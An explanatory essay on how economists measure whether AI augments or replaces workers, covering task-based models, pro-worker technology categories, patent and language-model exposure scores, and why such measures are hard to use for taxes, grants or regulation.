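# Measuring whether AI augments or replaces workers, and whether regulation can rely on the answer

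## What augmentation and replacement mean, and what a regulator needs from a measure

Augmentation means that a technology makes people more effective at work they still do, as a searchable glossary does for a translator. Replacement, which economists also call automation or substitution, means that the technology does a task a person did before. A program that translates a whole page replaces the translator, at least for that page.

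Many people would like governments to encourage augmentation and discourage replacement, for reasons that go beyond jobs. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argued that people who remain indispensable to production keep bargaining power at work and in politics, and lose it once machines can copy what they do. A law based on this argument needs someone to decide whether a given firm's AI augments or replaces workers. This is hard even with clear definitions, because few technologies act on a whole job at once.

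### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, such as drafting replies or checking invoices. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) applied this view to computers in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. They argued that computers substitute for people in routine tasks and complement them in nonroutine ones, such as solving an unfamiliar problem or persuading someone. The same machine often does both. A quick bibliographic search, for example, does some of a lawyer's legwork and improves the legal research. Using US data on occupations and workers from 1960 to 1998, the three economists found that labor moved out of routine tasks from the 1970s onward, mostly in the industries that computerized fastest. Almost half of the resulting shift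 in demand toward college graduates came from changes within occupations whose names had stayed the same, so a count of job titles would have missed that part.

The routine/nonroutine boundary has since moved, because AI can learn rules that nobody wrote down, but the task view still applies. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, describes the standard model, in which a firm compares the cost of using a person with the cost of using a machine for each task and picks the cheaper. People and machines compete for any one task, but they complement each other across tasks because the product needs every task done. A car, for example, needs both a welded chassis and brakes, so cheaper welding can mean more work for the people who fit brakes, provided that customers buy more cars.

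A technology can help with a task that stays with the worker, as better software helps an accountant, take over the task, or create new tasks, such as those of an app developer or a drone pilot. Some economists sort technologies more finely, into five kinds. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect and the arrival of new human tasks the reinstatement effect. They attribute the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to a combination of faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Used on its own, "displacement" has a plainer sense, the loss of jobs, hours or hiring that follows from a technology, and augmentation can cause that too.

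A machine's effect on demand for workers depends heavily on how much of their job it takes over. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast the automatic telephone switch, which did essentially all of an operator's job and sharply cut demand for operators, with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists. The economists spend the saved hours on the rest of their work, so demand for them may hold steady or even rise. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found a matching pattern in data on AI and machine learning from 2010 to 2023. Demand for an occupation fell as the average exposure of its tasks to AI rose, but it fell less where the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could shift their effort to the others.

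### One support team, several answers

Suppose a company has 100 customer-support agents, who each handle 100 queries a week. It buys an AI tool that drafts replies for the agents to correct and send, and each agent now handles 125. If customers still send 10,000 queries a week, the company needs only 80 agents, 20 fewer than it has. But a cheaper service may bring in more queries. At 14,000 a week, the company needs 112 agents, 12 more than it started with, even though the agents use the same tool in the same way.

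The number of agents equals the number of tickets divided by tickets per agent, so it rises only if tickets grow by a larger proportion than tickets per agent. Here the break-even point is 12,500 tickets. Whether the company exceeds it depends on demand elasticity (how strongly the quantity customers buy responds to the price), which the software does not affect.

A simulated labor market in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) also illustrates that the share of work AI does is a poor guide to how many people lose their jobs. The arrival of AI workers raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points when demand elasticity was 1.5, by 0.7 points at 4.0, and by 0.3 points at 8.0, which was too small to tell from zero. AI ended up doing about a third of the work in all three cases. That lesson applies to the support team, but the elasticities do not, because AI fills posts of its own in the simulation,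 whereas the drafting tool makes people faster. For the support team, any elasticity above 1 would add jobs if the company passed its whole saving on to customers.

At the level of the task, the drafting tool is replacement, because it writes the first drafts that people used to write.

For the agents who keep their jobs, this looks like augmentation, though not equally for all of them. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* studied a real case like this one, following 5,172 support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best and most experienced agents got slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) interpret this as automation of a scarce skill,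 which can augment workers who lack it. The tool supplies a good agent's knowledge of which answer fits the problem and leaves the agent to explain it politely, which many more people can do.

They support this with a small model. A product needs two tasks in equal amounts. Anyone can do the first, but only skilled workers can do the second well, until an AI arrives that can do it for anyone. Let *α* be the whole workforce as a multiple of the skilled workers, *c* the cost of the AI per unit of its task, and *β* the share of output lost when a person and a machine split a job that one person used to do. Firms adopt the AI when 2*α*(1 − *β*)(1 − *c*) is greater than 1. With *β* at 0.2 and *c* at 0.4, a workforce three times the size of the skilled group gives 2.88, so firms adopt the AI and the industry employs three times as many people as before. A workforce of only skilled workers gives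 0.96, so firms do not adopt it. The skilled workers' pay may still fall, because employers can now threaten to use the AI. A regulator who classifies deployments would miss this loss, because no firm has deployed the AI.

Workers can also lose from technology designed to augment them. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, compared the text of US patents with descriptions of job tasks to separate labor-saving from labor-augmenting inventions, then followed individual workers' earnings from 1978 to 2016. Labor-saving inventions lowered the earnings of the workers they affected. Labor-augmenting inventions raised employment and total pay in the affected groups, but the gains in individual earnings went to newcomers. People already in those jobs earned less afterwards, especially older and better-paid workers, whose skills were tied to earlier tools.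 The fall in earnings was smaller than for labor-saving inventions.

At the firm level, the answer is 80 or 112. Firms that adopt AI often grow. Hampole and colleagues found strong substitution within tasks but only modest effects on overall employment, because adopting firms became more productive and hired more.

A firm can add jobs while its industry loses them. Suppose the 4,000 extra tickets came from a competitor without the tool, whose agents each handle 100 a week. The competitor now needs 40 fewer agents and the company has hired 12, so the industry is down 28 jobs. Anyone looking only at the company's payroll would conclude that AI had created jobs.

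Current figures for this industry are mixed. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that worldwide call-center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarterly readings, but in none of the other 62 since 2009. Meanwhile, Philippine outsourcing, a broader category that employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The two trends may be connected. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labor is easier to trade between countries when language is too, and the assistant in *Generative AI at Work* improved the English of international agents. If Harrington is right, the same tool could add jobs in Manila and remove them in Ohio.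 None of these figures isolates the effect of AI, so this is conjecture.

### Four tests for a measure that a law can use

A government that could tell augmentation from replacement could tax firms that replace workers, make them disclose it, restrict the practice, or subsidize augmentation. American lawmakers have proposed similar measures for offshoring. The Keep Call Centers in America Act and a companion bill would make employers notify the Department of Labor before moving call-center work abroad, list those employers in a public registry, and cut them off from federal grants and contracts, according to *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, an article in the human-resources publication HRD. Both bills were still in committee in mid-2026. Offshoring is easier to regulate than replacement by AI because the work visibly moves, whereas a firm can subscribe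 to an AI drafting tool while its agents stay at the same desks.

In *AI, Automation and Taxation*, Bastani and Waldenström (2024) review models in which a tax on robots would be worthwhile, but they decline to recommend one in the near future, partly because it would require distinguishing between similar technologies.

A usable measure should capture the effect that matters, and two competent assessors should reach the same answer with it. An outsider should be able to check the result, and a firm should not be able to change the result without changing its conduct.

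A regulator first has to decide which effect it wants to measure. A task-level test would treat the support company the same whether it cut 20 agents or hired 12, which makes no sense if the aim is to protect jobs but may be reasonable if the aim is to protect bargaining power. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) treats exposure to a technology, its adoption, the reassignment of tasks and a change in employment as separate stages, so evidence about an early stage does not show what happens at a later one. A count of dismissals can also miss jobs lost through reduced hiring. In the low-elasticity case of *Displacement Is Endogenous*, 21.6 fewer people had work, 13.0 because of reduced hiring and 8.6 because of layoffs.

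Assessors can disagree about whether AI augments or replaces workers because they divide the same job into different tasks. Of two inspectors assessing the same support team, one might list "writing replies" as a task and find that a machine now does it, while the other might list "resolving customers' problems" and find a person doing it with better equipment. Both descriptions would be accurate. Agreed task lists would help, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that tasks are hard to identify and measure, especially while the technology is changing them. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb count the call-center assistant as automation because it does what people do, though they grant that it looks like support for the agents.

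It is hard for an outside inspector to check whether a tool has replaced workers. The inspector could obtain the company's headcount and perhaps its ticket volumes, but not the number of agents the company would have employed without the tool, which determines whether anyone lost a job to it. The company itself may not know that number. The job losses may also fall outside the company's own records. HRD reports that Commonwealth Bank of Australia wound back an arrangement with an offshore contractor after an AI rollout. Hundreds of jobs went, but no formal layoff process appeared on the bank's own books. An auditor who examined only those books would have found nothing to question, even if they were accurate.

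The last requirement guards against relabeling, which means changing how a firm describes, records or stages a deployment to get better legal or tax treatment, without changing its effect on workers. The support company could rename its agents "AI response supervisors", or make them click a button to approve each draft so that a human formally sends every reply. Neither step would save any of the 20 jobs, but either might move the tool from "replacement" to "augmentation" under a loosely written rule. How far a firm will go depends on how much it would gain from the label and how much the label would cost to get. Headcounts are harder to manipulate than job descriptions because a firm has to actually employ the people it counts, but it could still use contractors to get around the measure.

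A measure can work well for research and still fail on outside checking and relabeling, as the patent scores that Kogan and colleagues built do. Researchers use the scores to estimate average effects across very many workers, so errors about particular inventions do little harm as long as they aren't all in the same direction. A tax assessment concerns one firm and one deployment, so errors don't average out, and the firm can appeal. The inventors whose patents went into the scores also had no reason to care whether their wording sounded labor-saving. If a tax bill depended on it, their lawyers would make the wording sound less labor-saving before filing.

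## Classifying tools by design: three ways to help an aircraft mechanic

If a company's records don't show whether anyone lost a job because of software, an inspector could examine the software instead, perhaps before anyone has bought it. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) set out what to look for. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes "human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". This is a stricter standard than augmentation, because a tool can make people better at a job and still lower what the job pays.

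They define expertise as know-how for particular tasks, such as welding or translating. They think it earns high pay only when employers need it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both keep traffic from colliding, but guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. The main reason is that almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a guard within three days, while a controller needs years of classes and apprenticeship. Software that let crossing guards direct air traffic would greatly expand what they could do, but controllers' pay would probably fall sharply.

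### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five kinds. All five raise productivity, but they differ in their effects on the value of expertise and on labor's share of income, the part that goes to workers rather than owners of capital.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor's share of income | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting: makes workers more effective at tasks they already do | Electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Up or down | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
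| Capital-augmenting: makes existing machines better, cheaper or faster | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
| Automating: moves tasks from workers to machines | Cable-installing robot | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-leveling: lets less expert workers do a specialist's tasks | Blood oximeter | Up for newcomers, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
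| New task-creating: gives people work that did not exist before | Ethernet, fiber optics | Up | Up | Yes |

In everyday use, "augmentation" means the labor-augmenting kind of tool, and they rate its effect on workers as ambiguous. An electric cable stripper lets an electrician finish sooner. But if the price of cabling work falls proportionally more than the amount of work grows, electricians can earn less.

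Expertise-leveling technology helps some workers at the expense of others. A pulse oximeter lets a medical technician read a patient's blood oxygen in moments. Previously, a phlebotomist drew the blood, a lab technician analyzed it, and a doctor or nurse interpreted the result. The medical technician gains, but the others' skills become less scarce, and they may lose pay unless they can move on to harder work.

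Ethernet, fiber optics and occupancy-sensing lighting gave electricians new systems to plan and maintain. The work required scarce expertise, and nobody already held those jobs, so new entrants did not undercut existing workers. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore call only tools that create new tasks like these unambiguously pro-worker. They also think such tools matter a great deal in practice, citing an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

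The word "unambiguously" needs qualifying, though. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, some in new occupations such as warehouse picker, but most were easy to learn and paid little. Acemoglu and colleagues treat these jobs as more like additional work than new work. New work can also go to people other than those who lost the old work. After 1980, much of it appeared in professional, technical and managerial jobs, while automation mostly displaced production and clerical workers.

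Labeling tools in advance is also hard because a tool's design may not show how it will affect jobs. Ethernet was invented to connect computers, and an official reading the original designs could only have guessed at its effect on electrical work.

### The Automator, the Assistant and Liftoff

To show how the categories apply to AI, Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three tools for aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 aircraft and avionics mechanics and technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. Most train in the military or at a school approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and they must pass federal exams to become certified.

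The Aviation Maintenance Automator is a hard hat fitted with cameras, microphones, thermal sensors and laser distance sensors. It guides the wearer through each inspection and repair, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do the work. Its developers want robots to eventually do the physical part too. Mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them, because airlines would no longer need to pay for training and experience.

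The AMT Assistant, named for the mechanics' job title, is for technicians who already know the trade. They upload photographs, diagnostic data and notes, and the software recommends tests and procedures, fills in paperwork and estimates when the plane can fly again. It also generates practice cases, like a flight simulator for pilots. Acemoglu and colleagues stipulate that trials have found better diagnoses, cheaper repairs and faster learning. They call it "much closer" to pro-worker AI, but it also does some leveling, since it lets junior mechanics take on work that once went to senior ones.

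AMT Liftoff retrains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, first through virtual practice and then with live support on the job. Acemoglu and colleagues call it unequivocally pro-worker because they assume almost nobody does this work yet. They admit that such tools may be rare, and they expect today's trainees to resent a later version that brings in competitors even faster.

### What an inspector could see

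An inspector would learn little from the software itself. All three tools would need a model that interprets images and technical data, compares them with stored cases and displays a next step. The Automator displays an instruction and the Assistant displays a recommendation, but a developer could turn one into the other by rewording the on-screen text. Practice cases are easier to spot, but a developer could add them to the Automator without making anyone's training more valuable.

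Training requirements are more informative, at least in aviation, where mechanics' certification is documented. An inspector could compare an airline's ratio of certified to uncertified mechanics before and after it buys the tool. The presence of uncertified workers would prove nothing, because they already work under certified mechanics while they gain experience. An airline could also keep the same ratio but leave its certified mechanics nothing to decide. Most occupations have no such certificate. For example, no government exam separates a skilled support agent from a novice.

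The inspector could also read the rules on who may use the tool. The Assistant's license might restrict it to certified mechanics, but the airline or the developer could lift the restriction after the inspection. Such a rule also protects experienced mechanics from competition by shutting out the novices who would gain most. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend loosening occupational licenses so that less credentialed workers can use AI to do more, even though they rate the leveling this would cause as ambiguous.

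Staffing and pay after the purchase come closest to what the definition is about, but nobody can observe them while the tool is being designed. Even after the purchase, headcount alone could be misleading, since the Automator might raise the number of mechanics while lowering their wages. Pay would also depend on customers' demand, as the support team's headcount did.

Real tools raise the same problem. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two systems that manage low-wage workers. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant that gives custodians advice and prompts based on their work orders, and uses computer vision to check that they have finished. Amazon Flex is the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two differ little technologically and conclude that the difference is "intention rather than technology". They consider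 Empowerment Companion potentially pro-worker because its purpose is to support workers' autonomy. They do not know whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the assistant the way Amazon uses Flex.

Similarly, Johnson told MIT Sloan, the business school where he teaches, that the outcome depends on what leaders "want to do with AI". That may be right, but an employer can easily claim intentions it doesn't have, or change its mind after an inspection.

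Even when everyone agrees on the intention behind a tool, its classification may depend on how the work is managed. Since 2021 the US patent office has added AI to the software its examiners use to search for earlier inventions, including a feature called More Like This that finds documents similar to one the examiner has chosen. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the tool pro-worker, provided that examiners use the time they save for deeper comparisons. If examiners only do the same work faster, it may just save labor. The office could produce either result with the same software by changing how many hours it allows for each application.

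A Chinese delivery platform built a chatbot that converts speech to text and back, so that couriers with hearing impairments could phone customers. It closed the gap in customer reviews between these couriers and others. Acemoglu and colleagues call the chatbot pro-worker because it makes the couriers' skills more valuable, but that label does not seem to follow from their own categories. Other couriers were already making these calls, so the chatbot seems closer to leveling than to creating a new task. It is plainly a good tool, but two careful assessors could put it in different categories, which would matter if money depended on the classification.

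### Gans's objections

Joshua Gans, an economist who co-wrote *The Turing Transformation*, replied to the essay in his newsletter. He thinks the definition contains a paradox. To meet it, a technology must expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. If a tool gives more people a skill, those who already had it may earn less. He says workers' total income could even fall.

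Gans points out that the same is true of teaching. People who could read and write did very well when few others could, and universal schooling took that advantage away. By the essay's reasoning, education would be an expertise-leveling technology with mixed effects, yet nobody concludes that schools are bad for workers.

Acemoglu and colleagues can partly answer that "ambiguous" is not a criticism, since they say technologies outside their favored category may still be socially desirable. Schooling could be one of them. But this defense makes the label less useful to policymakers, because a government that subsidized only unambiguously pro-worker technologies would turn down some tools that do as much good as schools.

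Gans also doubts that anyone can predict a technology's consequences from its design. His example is a classroom tool that Acemoglu and colleagues are helping to develop, which diagnoses each student's difficulties and suggests groups and lesson plans. They expect it to make teachers' work more sophisticated, and say that schools "might ultimately want to hire more teachers". Gans hopes so too, but notes that the tool might instead let more people teach well, which would make it expertise-leveling.

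The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, took up his argument in *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) and added historical cases. Cash machines looked like a replacement for bank tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. An official classifying cash machines by design would have correctly called them automation, but could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about jobs. The post also predicts that AI will raise productivity and that higher wages will eventually follow, which is the kind of forecast it warns against. Acemoglu and colleagues report that British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century, while the textile industry was mechanizing.

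### One person's automation is another's augmentation

The disagreement is partly about which workers to count. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that automating a scarce skill helped less skilled workers in taxi driving, as it did in the call center. London taxi drivers typically studied for three or four years to memorize the city's streets. Now anyone can get the same knowledge from a phone, and taxi drivers' wages have fallen. But the United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times that number drove for Uber alone.

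Acemoglu and colleagues discuss the same industry and largely agree about what happened. They calculate that American taxi drivers and chauffeurs earned 67% of the economywide average in 2000 and 55% in 2018. They accept that ride-hailing gave work to millions and that the newcomers now far outnumber the old drivers. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb present ride-hailing as a success, but Acemoglu and colleagues do not call it pro-worker, because it turned the old drivers' expertise into a commodity. Inspecting the app could not settle this disagreement, because the two sides differ over how to weigh the newcomers' gains against the old drivers' losses.

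Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expect something similar in medicine, where software that diagnoses illness could lower the pay of some of America's 760,000 physicians and surgeons while letting 3 million registered nurses do more kinds of work. Machine translation is bad for translators, but one study found that it raised eBay sellers' exports by 17.5%. They also describe a British landscaper who wrote poorly until a mentor used OpenAI's technology to turn his rough notes into polished emails. Each of these tools replaces a skill some people have and helps others who never had it.

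Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that augmentation, which they define here as technology doing what people cannot do at all, can also harm workers. Computers and the internet fit this definition fairly well, yet both mostly helped people who were already well educated and well paid, and computers displaced many bookkeepers, clerks and factory workers. They therefore advise engineers to look for skills that earn unusually high incomes and build tools that let many more people benefit from those skills.

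An official could apply that advice more easily than the pro-worker definition, because public statistics already report what each occupation earns. But it is a test of whether a tool reduces inequality, and a tool could pass it while cutting the number of jobs. Workers might also gain nothing from a tool that passes, because, as Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb concede, the owners of AI might have enough market power to keep the benefits for themselves.

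### Why steer technology at all?

Gans also questions the case for intervening. Governments tax pollution because polluters do not pay for the damage they cause. He asks what the market fails to price here, and he finds it hard to connect the essay's short discussion of this question with the technologies it promotes.

Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* argues that when people lose their livelihoods, some of the harm falls on their neighbors and the wider society, through crime, alcoholism and drug abuse, and the employer who automates does not bear it. It also argues that workers lose bargaining power when software holds their knowledge, because a company can own that knowledge in software, while nobody can take it from a worker's head and sell it. The "trap" is that people who have lost their bargaining power cannot improve their position.

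Brynjolfsson thinks several groups favor automation too much. Engineers like to copy human abilities because a person has already shown that the task is possible. Managers can easily test a machine that takes over an existing task, but inventing a new service requires them to reorganize the business. As a result, companies could neglect augmentation even where it would create more value.

Acemoglu and colleagues add a reason based on bargaining. When a firm's profits depend on workers with specialized knowledge, those workers can command more than they would earn elsewhere. Managers can gain by making them replaceable, even with less productive technology, as long as shareholders' larger share makes up for the smaller total. They cite evidence that firms aim automation at such well-paid tasks. They also blame the business models of the leading AI companies, which have become good at selling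 automation, and a research culture devoted to building machines that exceed all human abilities.

Acemoglu and colleagues identify market failures, but nobody has estimated what they cost. They call their view that firms neglect pro-worker AI an "informal assessment" and say that no authoritative estimates exist. The abstract of the Hamilton Project version says that the failures "lead to systematic underinvestment", while the abstract of the working paper, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, says only that they "may lead to underinvestment". A government can charge for pollution by the ton, but it has no agreed unit for automation and no estimate of the harm each unit does.

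### Grants, purchases and taxes

A grant-maker can manage without either, because it only has to choose the proposals that look best within a fixed budget. It can ask what users must know, who will have access and what they will do with the time they save, and it can turn an applicant down without proving that the tool replaces anyone. Applicants will learn to describe any tool as pro-worker, but a funder can pay in installments and stop if the pilot doesn't match the proposal.

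It could also specify the results it wants instead of the kind of tool. Jobs for the Future, a workforce nonprofit, does this in *Advancing AI-Resilient Early-Career Pathways Request for Proposals*, which seeks early-stage pilots that improve job quality and access and strengthen early-career pathways.

The evidence behind such judgments is still thin. In *Advancing quantitative social science research*, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences says there are too few high-quality field experiments on introducing AI tools at work. Some effects also take years to appear. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a workshop that included officials from Singapore's Ministry of Manpower, sets six conditions for "genuine" augmentation, a stricter sense of the word than usual. Assessors can check three of them when a firm designs and deploys a system, and again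 in periodic reviews: whether there are still gains after counting all costs, such as checking and rework, whether people keep meaningful control, and whether someone is clearly accountable for errors. The other three concern learning, career paths and job purpose, which assessors can judge only by following workers over time.

Wu and colleagues explain why a tool could pass at first and fail later. AI tends to take over routine tasks that are easy to check, and junior workers develop judgment by doing those same tasks. An airline might install the Assistant with experienced mechanics who catch its mistakes, then find ten years later that their successors cannot, even if the software has not changed. Wu and colleagues propose that firms keep workflow records showing what the AI does, where people review or override it, how much total effort the work takes and how workers' skills change. A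 funder could require these records as a condition of payment, but it would need to check them against what workers say because the firm would write them.

Procurement gives a government more control, especially when it also employs the users. The patent office can buy a search tool and decide whether examiners can spend the time it saves on deeper work. Governments also buy enough to influence what developers build. Public insurance programs paid 43% of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a 2009 law used financial incentives and penalties to raise the share of American hospitals with electronic health records from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. But it is much easier to verify that a hospital has electronic records than that its diagnostic software makes nurses' expertise more valuable.

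A tax would have to cover firms that never asked for an assessment, and officials would have to classify every tool those firms use. An airline taxed for using the Automator could buy the Assistant and hand it to uncertified technicians. The correct classification could also change without any evasion. Airlines need experienced mechanics to use the Assistant partly because its advice is sometimes wrong, so each improvement to the software gives airlines less reason to employ them. Tax officials would have to repeat the assessment after every major update.

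Brynjolfsson wants governments to encourage augmentation, but he doubts that any official could define in advance which technologies augment people. He prefers broad incentives that leave the choice of technology to firms. Acemoglu and colleagues propose bringing tax rates on labor closer to those on equipment and software, which would not require tax officials to classify tools either.

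## Scoring occupations from patents and task lists

Officials could score occupations instead of judging every tool. Economists already do this to study whole labor markets. They compare a description of the work in each occupation with what a technology can do, then give the occupation a number. A law could base a tax or a reporting duty on that number. Only some of these scores are meant to separate augmentation from automation, and their definitions of the two terms differ.

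### Matching patents to occupations

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) used the text of every US utility patent issued between 1920 and 2018 to give each occupation two scores, one for automation and one for augmentation. They adapted the method that Kogan and colleagues had used to compare patents with job tasks. They define an automation innovation as one that substitutes for the labor that goes into an occupation, and an augmentation innovation as one that improves or extends what the occupation produces.

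They therefore needed two descriptions of each occupation. For the labor that goes in, they used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government handbook of workers' duties, and removed the job titles from it. For what comes out, they used the Census Bureau's index of job titles, which has roughly 35,000 entries for occupations, such as "Technician, fingernail". Census staff use the index to sort what people write on their forms, and add a title when a new one becomes common enough. They then matched patents to occupations in five steps:

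1. They cut each text down to its nouns and verbs.
2. They replaced each word with a word embedding, a list of numbers that places words with related meanings close together.
3. They averaged those lists for each text, giving more weight to words that few other texts contain.
4. They calculated how closely each patent's average pointed in the same direction as each occupation's, a measure called cosine similarity.
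5. They kept the 15% of patent-occupation pairs that were most similar in each decade and added up the patents for each occupation, counting heavily cited patents for more.

An occupation's automation score comes from patents that match its duties, and its augmentation score from patents that match its job titles.

A 1976 patent for an "Automatic mail processing apparatus" matched the duties of mail handlers, so it counts as automation. A 1999 patent for a method of strengthening and repairing fingernails counts as augmentation because it matched the job title of fingernail technician. It gave technicians something new to sell, whether or not it made them faster.

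Another automation patent, from 1979, covers a wash-and-wear coat, and the method matched the patent to laundry and dry-cleaning workers. The coat reduces laundries' work because it needs less professional care, but customers buy it and laundries don't have to install anything. A tax on employers who deploy automation would not cover this kind of replacement.

The same patent can also be classified differently for different occupations. A patent on storing confidential information, for example, counts as augmentation for computer scientists and as automation for billing clerks.

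Autor and colleagues then compared the scores with job titles and employment from 1940 to 2018. An occupation with 10% more augmentation exposure gained new job titles about 1.8% faster over a decade. Automation exposure had no clear relationship with new titles once they took augmentation into account.

Augmentation exposure that was 10% higher raised an occupation's employment growth over a decade by about 0.36 percentage points, while automation exposure that was 10% higher lowered it by about 0.42 points. Inventors may be drawn to occupations that are already growing, so these estimates rely on breakthrough patents from two decades earlier. Later demand could hardly have influenced when those breakthroughs occurred. Estimates without that step showed a gain of 0.14 points and a loss of 0.10 points. The harm from automation appears to have grown after 1980 while the benefit from augmentation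 shrank, but the scores are too coarse to settle this.

These results are good evidence that the two scores measure different things on average, but they are less useful for classifying a particular occupation, because occupations that score high on one tend to score high on the other. The correlation between the scores was 0.63 for 1940–1980 and 0.74 for 1980–2018, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Autor and colleagues expected this, since many technologies both automate and augment, and growing demand for an occupation's output attracts inventors of both kinds. They add that their method may not separate the two cleanly. Their employment results depend on the occupations where the scores diverge, such as machinists, who had much more automation than augmentation after 1980, and industrial engineers, who had the reverse. An official who had to label each occupation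 as either automated or augmented would have a clear answer for machinists, but many other occupations would score high on both or, like the clergy, low on both.

### Asking a language model about each task

Patents take years to accumulate, so most scores for generative AI are based on whether current models could help with each task in O\*NET's lists. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), the most influential version comes from Eloundou and colleagues. They asked whether a large language model, alone or with additional software, could halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the work.

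*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains how the answers become scores. The score *α* covers tasks that a language model alone could speed up, *γ* adds tasks that need additional software, and *β*, which Eloundou and colleagues prefer, counts those added tasks at half weight. If a job has 20 equally important tasks, of which 4 need only the model and 8 need additional software, *α* is 0.2, *γ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4.

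These numbers don't distinguish helping workers from replacing them. Eloundou and colleagues also rated how fully a model could automate each task, and that rating had a correlation of about 0.94 with *β*, so the tasks where a model saves the most time are nearly the same ones it could take over. After reviewing measures like these, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues concluded that it is still unclear whether exposure is good or bad for workers. They also noted that the measures estimate what is technically feasible and ignore the economic, legal and social factors that determine whether firms adopt a technology.

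Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, asked a model directly whether technology would replace or augment workers. The model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged 18,797 O\*NET tasks under the conditions of each of 124 countries, about 2.33 million judgments in all. It first rated each task from 0 to 3. At level 0, technology offers no credible way to reduce labor on the task. At level 1, it may assist, but people still put in about as much work. At level 2, it could take over a meaningful share of the work, and at level 3, a large share. Only tasks at levels 2 and 3 count as exposed, and these get a second label of substitution, augmentation, both or unclear.

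Augmentation therefore has to save labor in this scheme. If a tool improved the support agents' replies without making the agents faster, Garg and colleagues would put it at level 1, outside the count. Under the definition in *New Frontiers*, the tool would be augmentation because it improves output.

The share of tasks rated as exposed ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. The same task can be rated differently in different countries. The model judged that software had largely displaced manual order entry in Australian securities trading, and that Burundi lacked the electronic trading systems needed for this. In every country, more tasks got the substitution label than the augmentation label, probably in part because the definition leaves out help that saves no labor.

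The most common label in many countries was "both", which covers 45% to 55% of exposed tasks. Garg and colleagues use it only when either outcome is plausible and the result depends mainly on workers' abilities or on how managers organize the work. So for about half of exposed tasks, a regulator could not determine from the score whether a particular employer is using AI to augment workers or replace them.

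### Asking workers and experts

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked people instead. An AI agent here means software that can plan and carry out work in several steps. Their Human Agency Scale has five levels:

- H1: the agent handles the task alone.
- H2: it needs minimal human input to do its best work.
- H3: the agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
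- H4: the agent needs human input to succeed.
- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Shao and colleagues treat H1 and H2 as suited to automation and the rest as suited to augmentation. On this scale, augmentation depends on how much the person does, regardless of whether the tool saves labor or improves the product.

In a survey run between January and May 2025, 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations rated 844 tasks that people do on computers, and each worker rated only tasks they knew. A group of 52 AI researchers and practitioners rated the same tasks, with at least two of them rating each one. The workers said how much collaboration with an AI system a task would need, and the experts said how much it would need with existing systems.

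The workers' and experts' majority ratings matched on only 26.9% of tasks. The workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts on 47.5% of tasks, and the experts chose the higher level on about a quarter. The experts most often chose H1 for 16 of the 104 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents. The workers most often chose H3 for 47 occupations, and chose H1 much less often than the experts did.

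Some of this gap may come from the survey's wording. It asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed", but Shao and colleagues interpret the answers as the level workers want. A travel agent who thinks a person is necessary and one who hopes to keep the job could give the same answer. The experts' ratings also reflect the systems of early 2025, and Shao and colleagues expect those ratings to change as AI improves.

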